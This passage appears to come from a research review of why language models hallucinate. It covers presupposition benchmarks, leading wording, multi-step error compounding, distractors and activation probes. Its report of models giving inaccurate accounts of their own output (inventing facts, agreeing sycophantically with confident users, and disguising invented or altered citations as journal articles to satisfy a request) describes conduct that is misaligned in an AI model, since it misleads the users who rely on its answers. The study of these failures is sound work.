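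All these methods give the model one fixed attitude to risk, but someone checking a drug dose needs a more cautious model than someone playing a quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. It notes that an earlier attempt failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains models to abstain according to their confidence. One of its main measures, how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, doesn't depend on the threshold or on how many questions the model can solve.

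*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) suggests that training on mathematics and code has led developers to neglect factual accuracy in long answers. But it warns that a model trained only for factuality could score very highly on both accuracy and detail and still be useless.

According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, OpenAI's stated aim is for its models to give a right answer rather than no answer, and no answer rather than a wrong one. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined far more SimpleQA questions than o4-mini, which fits this aim, but the figures don't show which change in training was responsible.

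### An experiment that would separate the causes

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on reasoning models, points out that the finished models being compared differ in data, rewards and training method all at once. It recommends starting from a single model, assigning different rewards at random, keeping everything else the same and repeating each training run several times.

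To separate the effects of rewards and reasoning, researchers could train copies of one hybrid model with and without credit for abstaining. They would then count how often each copy answers questions about facts it has not stored, with reasoning on and with it off. The invented figures below show what three explanations would predict.

| Explanation | No credit for abstaining, reasoning off → on | Credit for abstaining, reasoning off → on |
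|---|---|---|
| Reasoning causes guessing | 50% → 70% | 50% → 70% |
| The reward causes guessing | 70% → 70% | 30% → 30% |
| The reward determines how reasoning affects guessing | 50% → 70% | 50% → 30% |

Both causes probably contribute, and this design would let researchers measure how much each one does. They should also count right answers, since a model could guess less by declining every question.

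A model trained with reasoning switched off may still reason in its answers. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models this way and found that their responses with reasoning off became longer and more reflective. Their internal activations also became more like those of the reasoning mode. The researchers would therefore need to limit the length of the answers or check them for reasoning.

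## How a question that assumes something false changes the answer

The question "When was X founded?" assumes that X exists, while "Does X exist?" does not. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Calderon and colleagues found that neutral rewording made no overall difference to how often models answered correctly. Unlike neutral rewording, a presupposition adds information to the question, and that information may be false.

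*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter asking Mary how old the king of France is. Mary should reply that France has no king. If she says "65", Peter will conclude that she also believes France has a king. People often accept a presupposition they can't confirm, which linguists call accommodation. This usually does little harm in conversation, because most of what people presuppose is true. But a language model that accommodates a false presupposition has to invent an answer.

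### Questions about things that don't exist

It is hard to prove that a fact is missing from a model's training data, so some researchers ask about invented things. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, UnknownBench. It includes 2,078 questions about invented animals, foods, medicines and so on. It also has questions with false premises about real things, and real search queries in which the team replaced one noun with an invented word.

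GPT-4 did best, refusing 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. The base version of Llama 2 13B refused about 7% of each, while the version trained for chat refused 30.9% of the unanswerable questions and 13.4% of the answerable ones. The team identified refusals by searching for typical words, such as apologies, and may have missed some responses that corrected a false premise without using those words.

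*PhantomBench* applies the idea on a much larger scale, with 62,411 invented terms and names. Its researchers built the terms from real ones in medicine, science and law. They joined parts of different words, combining "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". They then replaced half the words in a real term with invented ones, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make names of events, places and creative works, they combined a common phrase with a rarer one. For example, they joined "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" to name a conference "Methods in Intelligent Human".

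The researchers searched for each result in Dolma, a collection of text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discarded any that appeared there. Absence from Dolma is good evidence that a term doesn't exist, but not proof, since the collection stops in 2023. A phrase can also make sense without ever having appeared in print. For example, the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" would naturally mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, so a model that explains it this way has hardly made anything up.

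Every term and name comes with questions about its existence, meaning, date and place. For some terms, there are also questions about the origin of the word, its uses and its relation to other terms. A second language model judges whether each response abstains, and the main measure is

hallucination rate = responses that do not abstain / all responses

Any information about a thing that doesn't exist is false, so nobody has to check the details of an answer. A response counts as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty, asks for context or suggests that the user meant something else. The measure misses some errors, though. The researchers read 64 abstaining responses and found false statements about related subjects in 11.

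### Rejecting a thing and then describing it

The researchers gave the whole benchmark to six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On average, these models failed on 16.2% of the existence questions and 33.4% of the meaning questions. Gemma 3 12B failed on 46% of the existence questions and 87% of the meaning questions. Without it, the averages would be about 10% and 23%.

The table shows hallucination rates for five models on 1,060 invented terms. The study covers 21 models in all, but most answered questions about smaller subsets of these terms.

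| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

When asked directly whether the invented terms were real, gpt-oss-20b accepted only 4% of them. Yet it answered 73% of the questions about where they were discovered or where they are used. A model can therefore reject a thing when asked whether it exists and still describe it when the question assumes it does. Someone who isn't sure a term is real would do better to ask whether it is first.

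However, a low failure rate on existence questions doesn't prove that a model can tell invented terms from obscure real ones, because a model that answered "no" for every unfamiliar term would also do well.

Presupposition can't explain the whole pattern. Questions about dates and places assume that a thing exists just as much as questions about meaning do, but Llama 3.1 8B almost never invented a date. For invented names, as opposed to invented terms, the assumption of existence made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed on 29% of existence questions, 29% of meaning questions, 33% of date questions and 36% of place questions.

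The researchers suggest that models invent more when a question allows a wider range of plausible answers. A model can work out a meaning for "entermolecule chemistry" from the parts of the term, but those parts don't suggest a date. This explanation fits the results for Llama and Gemini better than those for gpt-oss-20b, which failed most often on places.

Larger or more specialised models were not always more reliable. Llama 3 70B failed on 51% of the meaning questions about invented terms, about twice the 8B model's rate. On invented medical terms, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B had a hallucination rate of 47%, compared with 90% for the general version. But a medical version of Mistral 7B did worse than the original, and so did a legal version when asked about invented legal terms.

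### The effect of more reasoning

When gpt-oss-20b went from low to medium reasoning effort, its hallucination rate on invented terms fell from 55% to 41% on questions about their meaning, from 55% to 31% on questions about dates, and from 73% to 44% on questions about places.

These rates leave out unfinished responses. The model finished nearly every response at low effort, but at medium effort it finished 80% of its responses about meaning, 51% of those about dates and only 25% of those about places. The hallucination rate for places would have been 86% if all the unfinished responses had ended in a hallucination, and 11% if none had. We can therefore conclude very little from the apparent improvement on places.

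The result for meaning is firmer because, even if every unfinished response had ended in a hallucination, the hallucination rate would have been about 53%, still slightly lower than at low effort. So moderately longer reasoning did not make the model invent more on these questions. At high effort, the model finished too few responses for the researchers to report a rate.

The reasoning models hallucinated more than most of the ordinary ones, but Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, hallucinated at a higher rate than any of the reasoning models on every type of question.

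### Rare things and too much caution

People rarely ask about invented things such as entermolecule chemistry, so the results matter mainly if models treat obscure real things in a similar way. The researchers compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type, and terms or names. The rates for invented things correlated at 0.755 with those for rare real things, which appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma, but at only 0.322 with those for common things, which appeared at least 500 times.

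Invented things are therefore a reasonable substitute for rare ones when we want to predict how often a model will abstain. But the correlation doesn't show how often the models were wrong about the rare things, or whether they abstained on ones they knew.

Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B abstained most often when asked about invented things, but they also tended to abstain more on common ones, so part of their success may come from general caution.

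Methods for catching false premises about real things have a similar drawback. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested these methods on four sets of questions, including search queries, questions from Reddit and questions about cancer. In one common method, a model lists a question's premises and checks each one. In nearly every setting, methods that did better on questions with false premises did worse on ordinary questions, because they also rejected true premises.

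The next table shows how accurately Gemini 3 Flash judged presuppositions without documents.

| Presuppositions | False ones rejected | True ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer questions, reasoning off | 93% | 33% |
| Cancer questions, reasoning on | 98% | 22% |
| Questions built from Wikidata, reasoning off | 92% | 74% |
| Questions built from Wikidata, reasoning on | 92% | 72% |

Reasoning made the model more likely to challenge both true and false presuppositions in the cancer questions, but it made almost no difference on the Wikidata questions.

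How much this matters depends on how often people's questions contain false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found that about 13% contained one. If that rate applied to the cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off would judge about 41% of presuppositions correctly, while a checker that accepted every presupposition would be right 87% of the time. They acknowledge that the rate may be higher in medicine. But when they weighted their results by the 13% figure, simply asking the model the question worked better than any of the special methods.

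Other models often accept false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, but refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. A small Gemma model invented answers to about 26% of the same false-premise questions, so small size alone doesn't explain the high rate.

### False premises about facts the model knows

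A model has no fact to recall about an invented term. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether knowledge protects a model from a false presupposition by asking about the positions of four German political parties on subjects such as border controls. Some questions were direct, in the form "Is it true that the party is in favour of this?" Others were loaded, such as whether voters had discovered that a party held a view it actually opposed.

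GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly. But it rejected the false presupposition in only 38.1% of its responses to loaded questions, accepted it in 41.4% and was vague in the rest. Missing knowledge can't explain all of these failures, because even when the model had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false version all three times in only 53% of cases.

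Knowledge still helped GPT-4o reject false presuppositions. When it had answered at most one of the six direct questions correctly, it accepted the false presupposition all three times in 85% of cases. It was also right much more often on direct questions when the correct answer was "yes" (89.5%) than when it was "no" (63.6%). The researchers compare this to how people avoid contradicting each other to save face.

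In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested six models with reasoning on and with it off or set to the minimum. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests that assumed, to varying degrees, that the claim was true. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile, the neutral request asked the model to verify it, a stronger one said it was "widely accepted", and the strongest demanded a report confirming it.

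The table shows how often four of the models disagreed with false claims, first with little or no reasoning and then with more.

| Model | Neutral question | "Widely accepted" | Demand for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 73% → 79% | 48% → 63% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% → 80% | 62% → 70% | 37% → 55% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79% → 79% | 63% → 67% | 54% → 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% → 84% | 75% → 76% | 45% → 59% |

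Reasoning helped all four models resist leading wording but didn't remove its effect. Averaged over all versions, the six models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims when they reasoned. The last column is harder to interpret because a model that writes the report may simply be following instructions. The "widely accepted" column is closer to a pure test of wording.

Stronger wording also made models agree more with true claims. With reasoning off, gpt-oss-20b agreed with 47% of true claims when the wording was neutral and 76% when it was strongest. The stronger wording evidently pushed it towards agreement whether or not the claim was true, so a correct "yes" to a leading question is weak evidence that a model has learned the fact.

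Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-32B had reasoned and then supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but still reached the wrong conclusion. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report. Reasoning also made models more likely to take a side. On claims that were partly true, gpt-oss-20b gave a suitably neutral response 26% of the time with reasoning off and 8% at medium effort.

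A false premise can also conflict with something else in the prompt. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open models on sets of premises, some of which contradicted each other. Models trained only to follow instructions almost never detected the contradictions. Reasoning models did so more often, but still unreliably.

### Confident wording and short answers

A user can also influence the answer by sounding confident. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on false or controversial claims with different introductions, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that..." Confident wording made 10 of the models significantly worse at rejecting the claims, by up to 15%.

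Changing a statement into a question may help. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms to study sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The magazine article *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports that the study used 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that questions reduced the bias towards agreement by 24%. This evidence concerns agreement with opinions, so the effect on factual recall could differ.

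In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a user's stated opinion swayed the models, but the user's claimed expertise had a negligible effect. Leading wording does not always produce agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which examines questions ending in phrases such as "right?", cites an earlier experiment in which asking models whether they agreed with a classification biased them towards "no".

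Asking for a short answer can also make a model less reliable. Le Jeune and colleagues tested this partly with questions based on satirical news. For example, when asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections, one model named Italy. Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%.

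The researchers suggest that a short answer leaves too little space to explain why a claim is false, though a model can reject a claim in a few words, such as "That isn't true." Alternatively, a short answer may leave out text in which the model might have recalled a fact that contradicts the premise. Repeating the test on a hybrid model, with reasoning on and off, would help decide between these explanations, because reasoning gives the model room to recall such facts even when its answer must be brief.

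Models can be less likely to object to a missing fact when a question asserts a value for it than when the question asks for it. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, used arithmetic problems that left out a necessary fact. When the question asked for the fact, a small Gemma 4 model pointed out 87% of the time that the problem didn't give it. When the question asserted an invented value, the model objected only 49% of the time. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 83% and 72%.

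The answer also depended on whether the model could use the added information. When a question mentioned that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, a model replied that the problem gave no financial information. When the question instead said that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied and answered $42. This may be reasonable, since a user can legitimately suppose a price, and the prompt didn't tell the model to reject such additions. The same behaviour would be more worrying if the invented price came from a faulty search result.

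### Requests the model's knowledge can't satisfy

A request can assume something false without stating it. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Many of the best-known papers on these topics appeared at conferences, so a model might not know ten suitable articles. The prompt required the models to fill in every field and allowed no explanation, so they had no obvious way to decline.

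The table shows what happened to the 250 references in each setting. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other three rows, which should not overlap under Niimi's definitions.

| Type of reference | GPT-5.2, no reasoning → reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal → high |
|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 74.8% → 13.2% | 66.0% → 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% → 10.8% | 6.8% → 12.8% |
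| Invented paper | 8.0% → 10.8% | 6.0% → 12.0% |
| Remainder, apparently real journal articles | 12.4% → 65.2% | 21.2% → 49.2% |

With reasoning, one model cited a well-known forecasting paper as a journal article, though it had appeared at a conference, and added a false volume and page numbers. A reader who searched for the title would find a real paper and might not notice the errors. Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations of the instructions with distortions that are harder to detect.

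The combined share of altered and invented references rose from 12.8% to 21.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 12.8% to 24.8% for Gemini, though the rise in invented papers alone was statistically significant only for Gemini. But most of the drop in violations came from a much larger rise in apparently real journal articles. Reasoning seems to have helped both models find references that met the request, and also to have led them to alter or invent more of the others to fit it.

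The effect on accuracy differed between the models. The number of references with entirely correct details, whether or not they came from journals, rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 and fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. Niimi recommends that developers allow a model to say "I don't know" when it can't meet a request. The experiment didn't test that option, so it can't show how many false references the models would have left out if they had been allowed to return a shorter list.

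## Problems with more steps, irrelevant details or a changed format

A question can also become harder without assuming anything false. Zhao, Yan and colleagues suggested that questions a model doesn't know the answer to tend to need more steps and contain more distractions. But a model can fail a long or cluttered question even when it has every fact it needs, because it has more chances to make a mistake.

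### When any step can go wrong

Suppose a problem takes n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, however the other steps went. Then

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

At 95% accuracy per step, the model completes five steps correctly 77% of the time and twenty steps only 36% of the time. Solving for n gives the number of steps it can complete at a success rate of s:

n = ln s / ln p

A model with 95% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy, the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9%, about 693. Small gains on single steps can therefore make much longer tasks possible, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

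They then tested models on a task that required no stored knowledge, so missing knowledge couldn't explain any mistakes. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. With reasoning off, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

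The formula assumes that p stays constant, but the models became less accurate as the task went on. When the researchers edited a model's earlier answers to contain more errors, it made more errors at turn 100, so the steps were not independent. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models did just as well when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

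The formula also assumes that one mistake ruins the whole attempt. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open reasoning models, using 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They stopped each model partway through its reasoning, inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or unrelated text, and had it continue from that point eight separate times. Most models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps with reasoning in between.

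Lu and colleagues found almost the opposite. When they corrected faulty reasoning about technical documents, most cases still ended in a hallucination. The choice of questions may explain the difference, because a model can recover from a mistake more easily when it has the knowledge to notice it. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems the models could already solve, while Lu and colleagues started with ones the model had got wrong.

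### Missing facts and facts the model fails to combine

Suppose someone asks a model, "Which government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* later hold?" The model must first identify Shirley Temple and then recall that she was chief of protocol. It may lack one of these facts, or have both and fail to combine them.

Press and colleagues called the second problem the compositionality gap, meaning how often a model answers every part of a question correctly but gets the whole question wrong. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), they found that the gap didn't shrink in larger versions of GPT-3, because answers to single-step questions improved faster than answers to multi-step ones. Prompting the model to write and answer its own follow-up questions did a few percentage points better than ordinary step-by-step prompting.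 *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, reports that models usually identify the person or thing described in the first step but are much less successful at using what they know about it in the second.

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models a document for each step so that they didn't need to recall facts. They kept only questions that the models couldn't answer without all the documents. On English questions, Gemma 3 27B's score for how closely its words matched the correct answer fell from 56.1 for two steps to 48.8 for three and 40.5 for four.

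They also asked about each step of the two-step questions separately. When all the text was in English, the model answered both parts correctly in 14% of the cases where it got the whole question wrong. In the other 86%, it failed at least one part, so combining the facts was not the most common difficulty. Where the model answered both parts correctly but not the whole question, supplying the intermediate questions raised the average score from 7.2 to 39.8. In 10% of the cases where the model answered the whole English question correctly, it failed the question about the first step, so its answers to the parts don't perfectly predict its answer to the whole.

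Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested what happens when a model receives only the facts it is missing. They broke 1,500 problems into the facts or procedures each required, about four or five per problem. They asked the model about each fact ten times and counted it as known if the right answer was the most common response. The model then attempted the full problem twice, once without help and once with the facts it had failed to produce. The table shows the share of correct final answers.

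| Model | Wikidata questions, alone → with missing facts | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6% → 34.0% | 29.3% → 27.1% | 40.4% → 40.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1% → 90.9% | 24.3% → 26.3% | 58.6% → 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.8% → 91.6% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 85.0% → 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8% → 93.7% | 48.0% → 49.2% | 94.0% → 98.7% |

Missing facts explain most of the Qwen and GPT models' failures on the Wikidata questions, which makes sense because many of those facts had changed since the models were trained. On the programming problems, supplying the missing facts made almost no difference, so the main difficulty must have been something else, such as writing a program that works.

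The table gives little support for Feng and colleagues' claim that correct facts can make a model perform worse, since every drop in it is within the margin of error. The results for longer reasoning are stronger evidence. When the missing facts were supplied, switching on longer reasoning cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the Wikidata questions from 94.1% to 63.4%, but raised its accuracy in mathematics from 74.2% to 87.5%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the Wikidata questions didn't fall.

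Supplied facts often conflict with what a model has stored. For example, a model's training may have ended while Rishi Sunak was the UK's prime minister. If it is told that Keir Starmer now holds the office and asked where the prime minister's spouse was born, it may still reason about Sunak's wife. To detect such errors, the researchers also counted how often a model reached the right answer with reasoning that included every required fact. Llama 3.2 11B did so on only 13.1% of the Wikidata questions, although it answered 34.0% correctly. Some of its other correct answers may have relied on outdated facts.

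One early failure often led to others. Depending on the subject, the models' reasoning first went wrong at 8% to 15% of the required facts, and it missed a further 8% to 32% after an earlier failure. However, not every supplied fact contradicted a stored one, because a model could fail the initial test when it had no settled answer or couldn't recall the right answer it had stored.

### Irrelevant details

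Feng and colleagues also gave models the missing facts for many questions at once, so most of the facts were irrelevant to any one question. With facts from 500 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's share of right answers with complete reasoning fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1 mini's stayed at 70.8%. The necessary facts were still in the prompt, so the small model's problem was finding or using them.

Research on this problem began with school mathematics. In 2023, Shi and colleagues made a test called GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to word problems, which substantially reduced accuracy, according to *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning models' accuracy on GSM-IC remained high as their reasoning grew longer, so they designed tasks on which longer reasoning would lower accuracy.

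In the simplest task, the model reads that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2, but up to five distractors, such as statements about probability or pieces of Python code, separate the description from the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the mathematical distractors and to about 80% with the code. It sometimes reached the simple answer in its reasoning and then returned to the distractors.

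These figures come from tests in which the researchers set the reasoning budget. They also let models choose how long to reason, sampled five responses to each question and compared the shorter responses with the longer ones. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, since confusion can also make a model reason for longer. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the budget. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined in both kinds of test, which is more convincing evidence.

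In another task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this, evidently by providing evidence about which details mattered.

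In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added longer distractions to 11 existing tests. Some distractions were random documents or unrelated conversations, and others were texts that a language model wrote to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. The table shows some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated conversation | Similar text |
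|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Multi-step questions with documents (MuSiQue) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |

The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so each drop in score amounts to one or two of them. The similar texts lowered scores most on MuSiQue, where the model had to find its answer in documents and could mistake one of these texts for evidence. This error is different from failing to ignore irrelevant text.

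Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80% in leading models, but the 80% drop was in a small model, R1 Distill Llama 8B. It is also that large partly because they used the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, about 45%. They too found that accuracy declined as reasoning grew longer with distractors present.

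Training can reduce the problem. Qwen3-4B's score with similar texts rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when the researchers trained it with rewards for right answers on problems containing distractors, and to 33.4 when they also rewarded it for identifying the useful information.

In such tests, the effect of extra steps is easy to confuse with the effect of distractors. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), every model did worst on four-step questions, but each extra step also came with an extra chain of misleading documents, so either or both could have caused the decline.

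### Layout, order and familiar patterns

Several studies have found that changing a prompt's appearance can also matter a great deal, even when the problem stays the same. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which labelling multiple-choice options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models. *JudgeSense* (2026) cites research that attributes up to half of the variation in a model's performance to changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

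Hua and colleagues argue that much of this effect comes from how answers are scored. A program that looks for an exact phrase will reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Another common method ignores the model's written answer and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, but those probabilities can depend on how the prompt labels the options.

Researchers gave seven models questions from six sets, using 12 prompt templates for each. With the probability method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model compared the answers with the correct ones, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. A carefully written program for checking mathematical answers also gave stable results, so stable scoring doesn't require a language model.

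One objection is that language models used as graders may themselves be sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini compared pairs of responses to ten questions under two versions of the grading instructions. For only seven questions did it usually prefer the same response under both versions. But choosing the better of two responses leaves more room for judgement than checking an answer against a known answer. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on the science questions with a second grader, and their human annotators mostly agreed with the first grader.

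The human annotations show that answers to individual questions can change with the format even when average accuracy is stable. The researchers took 50 questions from each set and checked one model's answers under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 88% of the SimpleQA questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA questions. The models always selected the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Format therefore seems to affect average accuracy much less than earlier studies suggested, but it can still determine whether a model gets a particular hard question right. Ganesh and colleagues also found stable averages and changing answers when they shuffled multiple-choice options.

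The order of the information can matter too. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* reports a severe drop in accuracy when the facts and rules in a logic problem don't follow the order of the proof. Meng, Mohammed and Monz found a similar effect when they put the document for the second step before the one for the first, but they tested only questions where the model had failed the first sub-question.

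Familiar wording can lead a model to solve a puzzle it already knows instead of the question asked. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. In one, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model must give the number of rooms. The answer is 1, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and began calculating. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, adding distractors tended to make the models more accurate, especially OpenAI's o3, probably because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

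The style of a model's own reasoning also affects its accuracy. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning so far and let the model continue, accuracy fell more consistently than when they inserted errors. The paraphrase kept the meaning but removed phrases such as "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style. Expressions of doubt normally made up about 15% of the sentences, but only about 7% after the paraphrase.

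### How well the number of steps predicts failure

The number of steps a model can manage depends greatly on whether it reasons. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one response with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per step. But a model can add numbers in groups, so this task is easier than one where each step depends on the last.

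*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a logic problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed as soon as the problem took more than one step, while the error rate of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose with the number of steps but stayed below 1%.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, all seven of the small, ordinary models tested scored 100% without reasoning on chains of 128 "if … then" rules, and most of the 16 models coped with at least 32 irrelevant rules. The correct answer in both tests was always "True", which the ordinary models usually gave even when the rules contradicted each other. Their perfect scores therefore don't prove that they followed the chain.

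Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *APIFlow-Bench*. They gave 19 models tasks that involved sending requests to simulated online services, such as renewing an expired login and retrieving a reading. The models attempted each task alone and as part of a chain of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single tasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of the 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. The average across all the models was 74%, against a prediction of 41%, after excluding two groups of chains because each contained some that no model could complete.

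The grading explains some of this difference. A chain counted as complete if the final task and any earlier tasks it depended on were right, so a model could skip the other steps without penalty. Success on different steps may also be correlated. If a model always succeeded in 95% of the simulated services and always failed in the rest, it would complete 95% of the chains at any length.

Longer chains were still harder, since the average was 93% on single tasks. In 77% of the failed 20-task chains, the model did the required work but submitted a final answer with something wrong or missing, rather than losing track halfway through. Nearly all of these failures came from two of the nine simulated services, so the particular task seems to have mattered more than the chain's length. The models asked for clarification or reported that they were stuck in only 7 of the 219 failed attempts.

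## Whether models register internally that they do not know

When a model gives a wrong answer, its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) may still contain a signal that the answer is likely to be wrong. Researchers with access to the activations can look for this signal before the model writes anything. If the signal exists, a model that guesses may be failing to use information it has.

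### How a probe works

At each token and in each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from questions for which they already know the outcome, such as whether the model answered correctly. They adjust the probe's weights until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, leaving the model unchanged. They then test the probe on new questions. The same method can predict whether a question is answerable.

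Suppose h had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −1, and b was zero. The weighted sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the probe would estimate a chance of about 65% that the answer is right.

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy. Suppose a probe gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.83, even though the probe would then give each right answer less than a 10% chance of being right.

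A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with right answers, such as the question's topic. To find out whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what the model does.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, to look for features that were active on one group but not the other.

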